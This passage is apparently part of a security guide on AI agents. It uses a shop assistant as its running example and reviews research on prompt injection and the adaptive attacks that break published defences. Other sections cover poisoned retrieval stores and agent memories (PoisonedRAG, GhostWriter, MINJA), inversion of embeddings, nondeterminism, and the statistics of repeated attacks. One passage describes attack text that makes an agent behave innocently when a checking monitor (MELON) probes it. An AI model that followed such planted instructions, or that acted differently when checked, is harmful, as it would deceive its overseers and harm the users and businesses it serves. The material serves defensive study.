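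Defences based on training did no better. StruQ and MetaSecAlign both fine-tune a model on examples of injections to teach it to ignore commands in the data. Fixed attacks on MetaSecAlign had succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, the reinforcement learning attack made the model print the attacker's chosen phrase in every case tested. The successful texts often imitated messages from the system itself, which suggests that the models had learned what typical injections look like more than whose instructions to follow. The jailbreak defences also failed. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which relies on training, and 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised prompt.

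A detector is usually a second, smaller model that classifies the text as safe or unsafe. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. One successful text claimed that a new company policy required anyone who moved a calendar appointment to log the change by deleting a certain tracking file. The wording is not suspicious in itself. A detector could recognise the attack only if it knew the company's real policies, and one strict enough to block every such note would also block many genuine ones.

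Two defences in the study used information that the attacker supposedly lacks. One of them, Data Sentinel, asks a checking model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspect text. It treats a failure to repeat the word as a sign that the model has been hijacked. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time, using texts that kept the appearance of the original task while redefining its terms. One text turned a request to judge a message's sentiment into a spam check by telling the model to treat negative sentiment as a sign of spam.

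The other, MELON, runs the agent a second time but replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the instruction must have come from the content, not the user. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON. It succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how MELON worked, because the text could tell the agent to behave innocently whenever someone asked it for a summary.

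These figures don't predict what would happen to the kitchen shop, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, access to the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone emailing a malicious attachment to the shop would see neither that score nor the assistant's internal reasoning. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But every detector except Model Armor is open to inspection, so an attacker could practise on a private copy before sending anything. The results are strong evidence that the earlier near-zero figures overstated the defences' strength because they came from tests against old attacks.

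Nasr and colleagues mention one kind of training that has produced meaningful robustness, at least in image recognition. Developers generate new attacks against the model throughout training, instead of using a fixed set, so the attacks improve as the model does. The robustness still extends only to the kinds of attack covered in training.

### Injection rates in current models

OpenAI now trains its models in roughly this way, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found the reverse on a selection of their own tests, where the human contestants together succeeded in every scenario and the search attack in 69%. The two comparisons used different systems and rules, and OpenAI was testing its own tool. Even so, developers can no longer assume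 that skilled people are the strongest attackers.

The most widely used outside test comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. It ran a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that no model resisted every attack. The paper that resulted from the competition, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and developers publish their scores on it.

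Developers report these scores in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety and are published when it is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives results from Gray Swan's benchmark and OpenAI's own test. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 appeared in July, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its comparison of several companies' models. Gray Swan has also launched a tracker, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises. The tracker is newer than both cards, since it covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

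| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, using GPT-Red | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's benchmark, 1,810 attacks, in OpenAI's card | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, in Anthropic's card | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |
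| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Same | 15 | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's. Differences between the tests can evidently move a result by several points, so the figures don't establish that Astra is four times as easy to hijack as Opus 5. The gaps in the tracker are too wide for such differences to explain. Anthropic's models, which in the tracker include Claude Opus 5.5, came close behind Google's. At the other end, Nvidia's Nemotron was hijacked in nearly every scenario, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that chooses an open-weight model, which it can run on its own machines, may be giving up most of the resistance that the leading closed models have gained.

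OpenAI's figure of 0.21% is far lower than Gray Swan's 8.5% for the same model, and the number of attempts explains only part of the difference. Even fifteen attempts that each succeeded 0.21% of the time would succeed in at most about 3% of scenarios, so the attacks must also differ. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training as well as in testing, so Astra may be better at resisting that attacker than others. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside OpenAI, but they date from competitions in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release. They are closer to the fixed lists that Nasr and colleagues criticised than to an attack tuned against Astra. An attacker who could practise on Astra might do better than 8.5%.

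Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model used a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards around the model reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A screen gives an attacker many more places to put text, but the report doesn't establish that this caused the difference.

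Safeguards made a larger difference in Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. However, Anthropic designed both the scenarios and the defences, and some of Gray Swan's attacks still succeeded against the same model.

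### Reliability without a guarantee

Security engineers accept some defences that could be broken in principle. Someone could guess the key to an encrypted file, for example, but this would take more computing power than anyone has. A learned boundary between instructions and data could be adequate in the same sense if fooling the model took an impractical amount of computation. Nasr and colleagues consider this possibility, and distinguish it from a defence that an attacker could defeat by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day. Mathematicians can estimate how much computation the best known attack on an encryption scheme needs. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model, because testers know how often their own attacks failed but not how close they were to finding one that would work.

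The best argument for optimism is how quickly attack success rates have fallen. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against that model 33.6% of the time when the attacker had ten attempts. The rate for Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% with fifteen attempts. The set of attacks may have changed, but such a large improvement is unlikely to be an artefact. If developers keep training models against stronger automated attackers, finding a new injection might eventually take months of skilled work. Many criminals would then turn to something easier, such as phishing employees.

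But an average rate can understate the risk, because attackers don't pick their texts at random. Once someone finds a wording that works, they can send it to every company whose assistant uses the same model, until the developer notices and retrains it. Attackers also adapt, and when the tracker launched, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that they had begun using long passages resembling computer code, which models treat as genuine instructions.

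How reliable the boundary needs to be depends on what the model can do if an attack succeeds. Suppose the kitchen shop's program caps refunds at £50 and 1,000 attackers a year each make fifteen attempts to get one. If 2% of the attackers succeeded, the shop would lose about £1,000 a year, which it might reasonably accept. If the assistant could also email the entire customer database, a single success could be ruinous, and even the current attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 would be far too high.

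## Failures of retrieval and stored memory

A stranger can mislead the kitchen shop's assistant without giving it any instructions. Suppose the shop's knowledge base includes posts from its customer forum, and someone posts that the shop now accepts returns for two years, when the real limit is 30 days. If the program retrieves that post when a customer asks about returns, the assistant may promise two years, because the shop built it to answer from the passages it receives. A detector that looks for commands would miss the post because it contains none.

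Planting content in a document store so that a system later misbehaves is a form of poisoning. The planted content can be a falsehood that the model treats as true or an instruction that it follows, as in the injections described above. Retrieval can also fail without poisoning, by showing a passage to someone who has no right to read it or by supplying one that is out of date or contradicts another.

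### From document to context

Each step of retrieval makes some of these failures possible.

| Step | What the program does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Cuts each document into short passages | A rule loses the heading that dated it or restricted it to staff |
| Embed | Turns each passage into a list of numbers | The numbers capture the topic, so a false passage on returns looks much like a true one |
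| Index | Stores passages from every source in one searchable collection | The program drops the author, the access rules or the expiry date |
| Rank | Scores every passage by its similarity to the question | Anyone who can add text can imitate a question they expect |
| Insert | Copies the k highest-scoring passages into the context | The model can't check where a passage came from, and may take it as fact or as an instruction |

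Retrieval can fail without an attacker when outdated passages remain in the index. Suppose the shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 and published a new page without removing the old one. The two pages have nearly identical embeddings, so the program is likely to retrieve both, and the old one may rank higher because its wording is closer to the customer's question. If splitting the pages into passages removed the dates, the model can't identify the current policy.

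Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list freshness checks among the defences for retrieval. A rule that prefers newer passages would help the shop here, but attackers can present a falsehood as an update. The attack in *ToxicRAG* (2026) does this with a single document, which claims that the facts have changed and that several sources agree. The shop should therefore take a passage's date from its publishing system and ignore any date in the text.

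### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the standard experiment on planted falsehoods. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few passages to the document store. The attacker can't read the store or query the model. In the harder version, the attacker also has no access to the retriever, the part of the system that computes embeddings and ranks passages.

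A planted passage P must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that P is among the k passages most similar to the question Q. Ignoring ties, this means that fewer than k other passages score higher:

number of passages T with sim(Q, T) > sim(Q, P) is less than k

The generation condition is met when the model gives the attacker's answer with passage P in its context. Zou and colleagues checked this with P as the only passage, because they reasoned that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

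These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would be easy to retrieve but would contain no answer. The researchers built each passage from two parts, one for each condition. GPT-4 wrote a statement of about 30 words asserting the false answer, and on average it needed fewer than three attempts to produce one that led a model to give that answer. The researchers put the question itself in front of this statement, because no other text would be more similar to it. With access to the retriever's internals, they could optimise the opening part mathematically, but this seldom improved the results by much.

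The experiments used 100 questions from each of three public collections, whose stores held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. The attacker planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages to answer each one. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The rates for seven other models ranged from 88% to 98%. Without an attack, the PaLM 2 system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

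Separate tests of the question and the false statement confirm that both conditions matter. In the smallest store, the program always retrieved passages that contained only the question, but they produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Passages that contained only the false statement produced it only 69% of the time, because about half of them did not reach the context.

The researchers also planted an instruction that told the model what to answer when it met the question, but this changed answers no more often than simply stating the falsehood did. In the smallest store, the instruction succeeded 62% of the time and the falsehood 97%, partly because the program retrieved fewer of the instructions. In the 5.2-million-passage store, where nearly all the planted passages of both types reached the context, the instruction succeeded 93% of the time and the falsehood 99%.

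### Why a few passages are enough

Retrieval ranks passages instead of picking them at random. Five random picks from the store of 2.7 million would include one of the five planted passages only about once in 107,000 questions. Suppose the shop has a million genuine passages and retrieves five for each question, and an attacker adds three passages. A customer asks how long they have to return a damaged kettle. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

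| Passage | Similarity to the question | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage A | 0.94 | – | 1 |
| Planted passage B | 0.92 | – | 2 |
| Planted passage C | 0.91 | – | 3 |
| Returns policy | 0.85 | 1 | 4 |
| Damaged goods | 0.81 | 2 | 5 |
| Kettle warranty | 0.76 | 3 | 6 |
| Refund times | 0.72 | 4 | 7 |
| Delivery problems | 0.65 | 5 | 8 |
| The other 999,995 passages | Below 0.65 | 6 or lower | 9 or lower |

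The planted passages only have to outscore the few that are relevant to this question. The other 999,995 would not reach the context anyway, so adding another million unrelated pages would not weaken the attack. With five planted passages, the attacker could displace all the genuine ones from the context.

The attack is also hard to notice because it has little effect on other questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. A shop that tested its assistant on a sample of common questions would probably see nothing wrong unless the sample included the attacker's question.

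### Attacks in more realistic systems

In the main PoisonedRAG tests, planted passages usually filled the whole context. *ADMIT* (2025) criticises earlier work for letting malicious content dominate and for leaving the system without reliable sources. The PoisonedRAG results suggest that the share of planted passages matters. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages per question from the 5.2-million-passage store, only about a tenth were planted, and the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high for an attacker who supplied so little of the context.

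Later attacks need fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question and reports better results than existing attacks. *ToxicRAG* also uses one document per question, and its evaluation covers three question sets, four models and four retrievers.

Splitting documents into passages is a bigger obstacle to these attacks. *Confundo* (2026) points out that researchers often tested attacks on documents too short to need splitting. In a longer document, a cut could separate the part that gets a passage retrieved from the part that asserts the false answer, and neither would work well alone. Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that rescores the retrieved passages before the program chooses which to insert. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks lose much of their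 effect when a system splits documents and reranks passages, although an attack designed for those steps does considerably better.

The success rates of over 90% apply to simple retrieval systems and questions with short factual answers, and they come from models that are now several generations old. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded 52% to 72% of the time against an agent that searched the store several times before answering. But attackers don't need to guess the customer's exact words. The attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time when another model rephrased each question before the search.

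The attacker must also be able to add text to the store. This is easy when the store includes forum posts, reviews or public web pages, and harder when staff approve every document.

### Filters that depend on how the poison was made

Many published defences screen the retrieved passages before the model reads them, and some report almost perfect detection. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against poisoned retrieval. In eight, the planted passages demonstrably contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do. In five others, unusual length or repetition could reveal the planted passages. Twelve of the 21 did not report how many genuine passages the defence would wrongly block at the setting meant for deployment.

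To test the question's effect, Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else, an edit an attacker could make in seconds. The retriever still found 93% of the passages. But RAGuard, a published filter they rebuilt for the test, missed 76.3% of the edited passages, compared with 19.1% of the originals.

A second experiment shows how a common measure of filter performance can hide such a failure. A filter typically gives each passage a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. Researchers often summarise its performance as the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical passages with shuffled, meaningless words until they were as long as the genuine ones. Their own experimental filter still had a high AUROC of 0.953, but most of the planted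 passages now scored just under its threshold, and it missed 98.6% of them. Lowering the threshold until the filter blocked 5% of genuine passages reduced the misses to 32.1%.

Stricter filtering can also block genuine passages. One method the pair tested, which removes passages that contradict one another, blocked 42% of the genuine ones. These results come from four document collections and rebuilt versions of other people's filters, which may differ from the originals. They still agree with Nasr and colleagues' finding on prompt injection that defences look strongest against the attacks their developers had in mind.

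A simpler option is for the shop to control what enters the index. It could answer policy questions only from pages its own staff have approved, and use the forum only for questions such as which kettle is quietest. An ordinary program can enforce this rule by recording the source of each passage, without judging whether the text is true. The rule doesn't protect against a dishonest employee, or an honest one who approves a false page.

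### Access rules that do not follow the text

A staff-only page usually loses its access rule when a program indexes it. The shop's staff handbook, customer database and forum each check a user's permissions, but the indexing program has to read all three, so it uses an account that can open everything. Unless its developers planned for this, the program copies the text without the permissions, and a customer may then get an answer from the staff handbook.

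The most dependable repair is to filter when the question arrives. The program stores each passage's access rule beside it, checks the identity of the person asking, and searches only the passages that this person may read:

retrieved passages = top k by similarity among {T : the user may read T}

If the retrieval program removes passages the user isn't allowed to read before they enter the context, the model can't reveal them, however the request is worded. If the program picks the top five passages before checking permissions, it may have to remove four of them, leaving the model with too little information to answer well. Permissions must also stay current, because a permission copied when the documents are indexed will still grant access to an employee who leaves the next day.

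Filtering after generation means checking the model's answer for restricted material. By then the model has read the passage, and the filter has to recognise its content in a paraphrase, a translation or a one-word reply to "Is the limit above £50?" An agent may also have used the information in an email or a database query before there is an answer to check. Checking the output can catch mistakes, but it can't replace the check before retrieval. Even the earlier check would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee had permission to read both the confidential files and the stranger's email.

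Hidden context is text that a developer gives the model directly, rather than through retrieval, and does not mean users to see, such as instructions, tool descriptions and internal policies. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that the 2026 list tells developers to assume users can discover this text. It also tells them to keep passwords and access tokens out of it, and not to rely on it as the only control over what a user may do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise advise treating prompts as recoverable configuration, and note that the harm depends on what a prompt contains. The shop loses nothing if a customer learns that the assistant has been told to be polite, but if the instructions contain a staff discount code, any customer could get it by asking the right question. Document permissions do not help, because the code is in every context.

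### Recovering text from embeddings

Sharing an index of embeddings may expose what the original passages said, even after the passages themselves have been removed. Search works only if the embeddings preserve much of what the text means, and an attacker may be able to turn that information back into words. A company might overlook this risk because an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers.

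In 2023, John Morris and colleagues showed that an attacker can often recover the original wording of short passages from stolen embeddings. Their method generates a guess at the text, computes the guess's embedding, and repeatedly revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the stolen one. The attacker had to be able to run the same embedding model on new text. In 2025, Jha and colleagues, including Morris, weakened that requirement by translating embeddings from an unknown model into the format of a known one.

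The shop should therefore protect its embeddings as carefully as the customer records they came from, and delete them when it deletes the records. OWASP warns, according to SC Media, that when several companies share a system, an attacker may be able to infer information about another company's documents even with authentication controls in place.

### Memory that an agent writes for itself

An agent's long-term memory works much like a document store, except that the agent writes the entries. These are facts, summaries or records of completed tasks, and a program later retrieves the ones most relevant to a new request. Restricting who can edit the store doesn't keep malicious entries out, because the agent will save things that strangers tell it.

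*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack of this kind called GhostWriter. In the first session, an office assistant processes an email in which the attacker claims that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address as a useful fact. Days later, in a new session, the user asks it to email that colleague. The program retrieves the saved address, and the assistant sends the message to the attacker. Nothing in the second session looks suspicious, because the user's request is legitimate and the false address comes from the assistant's own notes.

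The researchers tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. The agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. The most resistant system was ExpeL, which uses its memories more as examples of past work than as facts. Depending on the model, 28% to 63% of attacks on it succeeded.

Tools for detecting prompt injection were little help. One specialised detector caught none of the emails. GPT-5.4-mini, asked to look for injections, recognised 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely stated a false fact, which was also harder to detect than a command in poisoned documents.

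Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, that uses a model to judge each entry before saving it and can screen entries again on retrieval. Its strictest policy together with the retrieval screen reduced attack success to below 12% with three of the models and 20% with the fourth, and the agents performed their normal tasks nearly as well as before. A less strict policy calculates a vulnerability score:

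vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

Type is 1.0 for an instruction and 0.1 for contact information, and origin is 0.2 for an untrusted email. The policy rejects entries that score 0.6 or more. A stranger's email that changes a colleague's address scores only 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, so the policy would let through the study's main example of an attack. The attackers in the study did not know about the defence, so even the results for the strictest policy are probably optimistic.

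### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could poison a memory shared by many people. In one example of the attack, called MINJA, a hospital agent answers questions from patients' records and saves its reasoning as an example for later answers. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent accepts this, looks up B and saves the exchange. The attacker repeats this with similar questions, shortening the claim each time. Because the agent copies its earlier reasoning, the memory eventually contains normal-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B. When someone else asks about A, the agent retrieves these entries as examples and may return B's prescription.

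In tests with medical records, online shopping and general knowledge questions, the agents produced the attacker's reasoning, ready for storage, in 98.2% of attempts. On average, 76.8% of later questions about the victim then led to the wrong result, ranging from 57.0% on one set of medical records to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

MINJA requires a memory shared between users, and in these experiments the memory started with at most four entries. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of other users' questions from 25 to 100, its success rate on one set of medical records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate changed little for the other set or for the shopping agent.

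The effect was much larger in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), where the agent's memory began with six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient as the attack. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with a small Llama model. The tests covered only one pair of patients, and the agent compared questions letter by letter instead of by embedding, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. The drop still fits the rule for poisoned documents. A planted entry competes mainly with other entries about the same subject, so a patient with many genuine entries is harder to target than one nobody has asked about.

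Giving each user a separate memory would block this route. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over someone's account, but that is much harder, and conventional security already addresses it. Detection worked less well. A general prompt asking GPT-4o to flag risky questions caught 123 of 135 attacks on a medical agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. A prompt written for the medical attack caught 131 of those 135 attacks but none of the 135 on the shopping agent.

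How an agent saves its memories also affects whether an attack succeeds. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that MINJA is less effective when a system extracts or summarises information before storing it, because rewriting can remove the reasoning that the attack relies on. The paper then presents an attack built to survive the rewriting. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes another attack, EvoBreak, which spreads its effect over several tasks and memories that are individually harmless. A reviewer who approves memories one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them.

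## Behaviour that varies from run to run

If the kitchen shop's assistant receives the same malicious ticket twice, it may ignore the hidden instruction the first time and obey it the second. Engineers call this nondeterminism, a word they use for four different things. The software that runs the model picks tokens partly at random. Small numerical differences can change the output even without a random choice. Slightly different wording can change the answer, and so can a provider's update to the model.

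Strictly, nondeterminism means that the same system gives different outputs for the same input. Random sampling and numerical differences fit that definition. Rewording a ticket changes the input and updating the model changes the system, so neither counts. Engineers can remove the randomness and the numerical differences, which makes the assistant somewhat slower, but its output would still vary with rewordings and updates.

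### Random sampling

At each step, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the assistant's next word has a 90% chance of being "approved" and a 10% chance of being "declined". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these chances to about 99% and 1%, while raising it to 2 makes them 75% and 25%. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so by convention the software always picks the token with the highest score. A developer might expect this setting to give the same reply every time.

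### Different answers at temperature zero

In practice it usually doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 paper from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

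Thinking Machines found that variation in a model's generated text does not come from graphics processors finishing parallel additions in an unpredictable order, although this is a common explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave results identical to the last bit.

The order changes because a server handles requests from many users together in a batch. When the batch is small, it may be fastest to split a long sum among several processor cores and combine the parts, whereas in a large batch each core can do a whole sum. The two methods add the same numbers in different orders, so the scores for the shop's ticket depend slightly on how busy the provider is, which the shop can't see or control.

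The difference is tiny and matters only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. But once the software picks a different token, the model computes every later token from a different text.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight.

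The company then rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement. Thinking Machines had done little to optimise the new code, so the slowdown could shrink further.

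The experiment used one question and one model, so 80 in 1,000 can't be taken as a typical rate. But it shows that numerical variation is an engineering choice, not an inherent property of language models. Whoever runs the server makes that choice, so if a company rents its model, the provider decides.

### What determinism would buy

Determinism would make failures easier to investigate. If the assistant refunded the wrong order, the shop's engineers could replay the ticket, see the same mistake and test whether changing the instructions prevents it. They could do this even with random sampling if they had recorded the random numbers. Today they may replay the ticket ten times without seeing the failure.

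Making the assistant deterministic would not make it any safer on that ticket. A deterministic assistant that obeys a malicious ticket once will obey it every time. This could even help an attacker with access to an identical system, who could search for a text that works there and be sure it would work on the shop's assistant.

Tests of a deterministic assistant also can't show how it will handle inputs that nobody has tried. A test on 10,000 tickets would establish how it handles those tickets, but only if the rest of the context stayed the same. In a live agent the context rarely stays the same, because the order history, retrieved passages and saved memories change from day to day.

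### Rewordings and updates

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of a task affects agents' performance. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of agent tasks, and had a model write five paraphrases of each task. Some models did much worse on the paraphrases than others, and the newest generally showed only a modest improvement. Oddly, most models coped better when the researchers made their tools fail at random than when they reworded the request.

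Conventional programs can be just as sensitive to small changes. A program that refunds up to £50 treats £50.00 and £50.01 differently, but a reviewer can read the limit in the code and test on both sides of it. Nobody can list the rewordings that would change a model's decision. The automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues exploited this by rewriting a text repeatedly until some version got through.

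A provider's update can change many of these decisions at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reported that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use without the usual additional safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A customer who switched to it for better resistance to injection would also have got a model more willing to help malicious users.

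Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, describes other differences from Opus 5, including how the model responds to pasted text and when it refuses. Developers can read such a guide before switching, as they would read the release notes for a new version of a library. But a library's supplier can usually identify which lines of code changed, while the guide can only describe tendencies in the model's behaviour.

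A new model does not always get a new name. In October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name as its predecessor. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the upgraded model as significantly more robust against known attacks than the earlier one. Someone who knew only the name could not have told which version's test results applied.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

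Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Passing hundreds of tests in a row is weak evidence that failures are very rare. If the assistant mishandles a ticket 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 300 tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 passes with no failures, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 passes with no failures. The bound applies only to the ticket tested, or to tickets drawn at random from the same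 source, so it doesn't cover a new ticket written by a criminal.

Testers usually have to estimate p from a small number of runs, and putting the observed rate into the formula tends to give an answer that is too low. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased alternative for s successes in N independent runs:

estimated P = 1 − (ways to choose k of the N − s failures) / (ways to choose k of the N runs)

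If an attack succeeded once in ten runs, the simple formula gives a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The unbiased estimate is 50%, because half of the possible groups of five runs include the successful one. With so few runs, either figure could be far from the true probability.

Errors also accumulate within a single task. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being correct, it completes all 20 correctly in about 82% of runs (0.99²⁰). Real steps are seldom independent, since an agent that misreads an order number will probably get several later steps wrong too. With the same 1% error rate per step, the share of error-free runs could range from 80%, if no run contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same runs.

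### The hijacking tests of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published two experiments that separated the effect of improving an attack from the effect of repeating it. Both tested indirect injection against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues later used.

In the first experiment, staff from the American institute and its British counterpart wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one did 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, which they were not designed for.

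The second experiment used five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts.

Anthropic and others have long since replaced this model, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. But they show how much a result can depend on the tester's effort. The strongest attack written for this model hijacked the agent in most cases, while a tester who ran only the standard attacks would have judged the agent fairly safe.

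### When attempts are not independent

CAISI's second result also shows where the formula goes wrong. If every task had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of all 25 attempts on a task failing would have been less than one in a billion, and the success rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100% instead of 80%. The tasks were evidently not equally easy, and some attacks kept failing however often the testers tried them.

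More recent tests show the same pattern. The Decoder reports results for Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had 200 attempts at each scenario. The fourth column below gives the formula's prediction if every scenario were equally easy to attack.

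| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Same | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
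| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The observed figure is lower in every row. Differences between scenarios always have this effect, because once the attacker has broken an easy scenario, further successes there don't raise the figure. In the last row, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario. The attacker therefore succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts in that scenario and never in the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the success rate in any of them.

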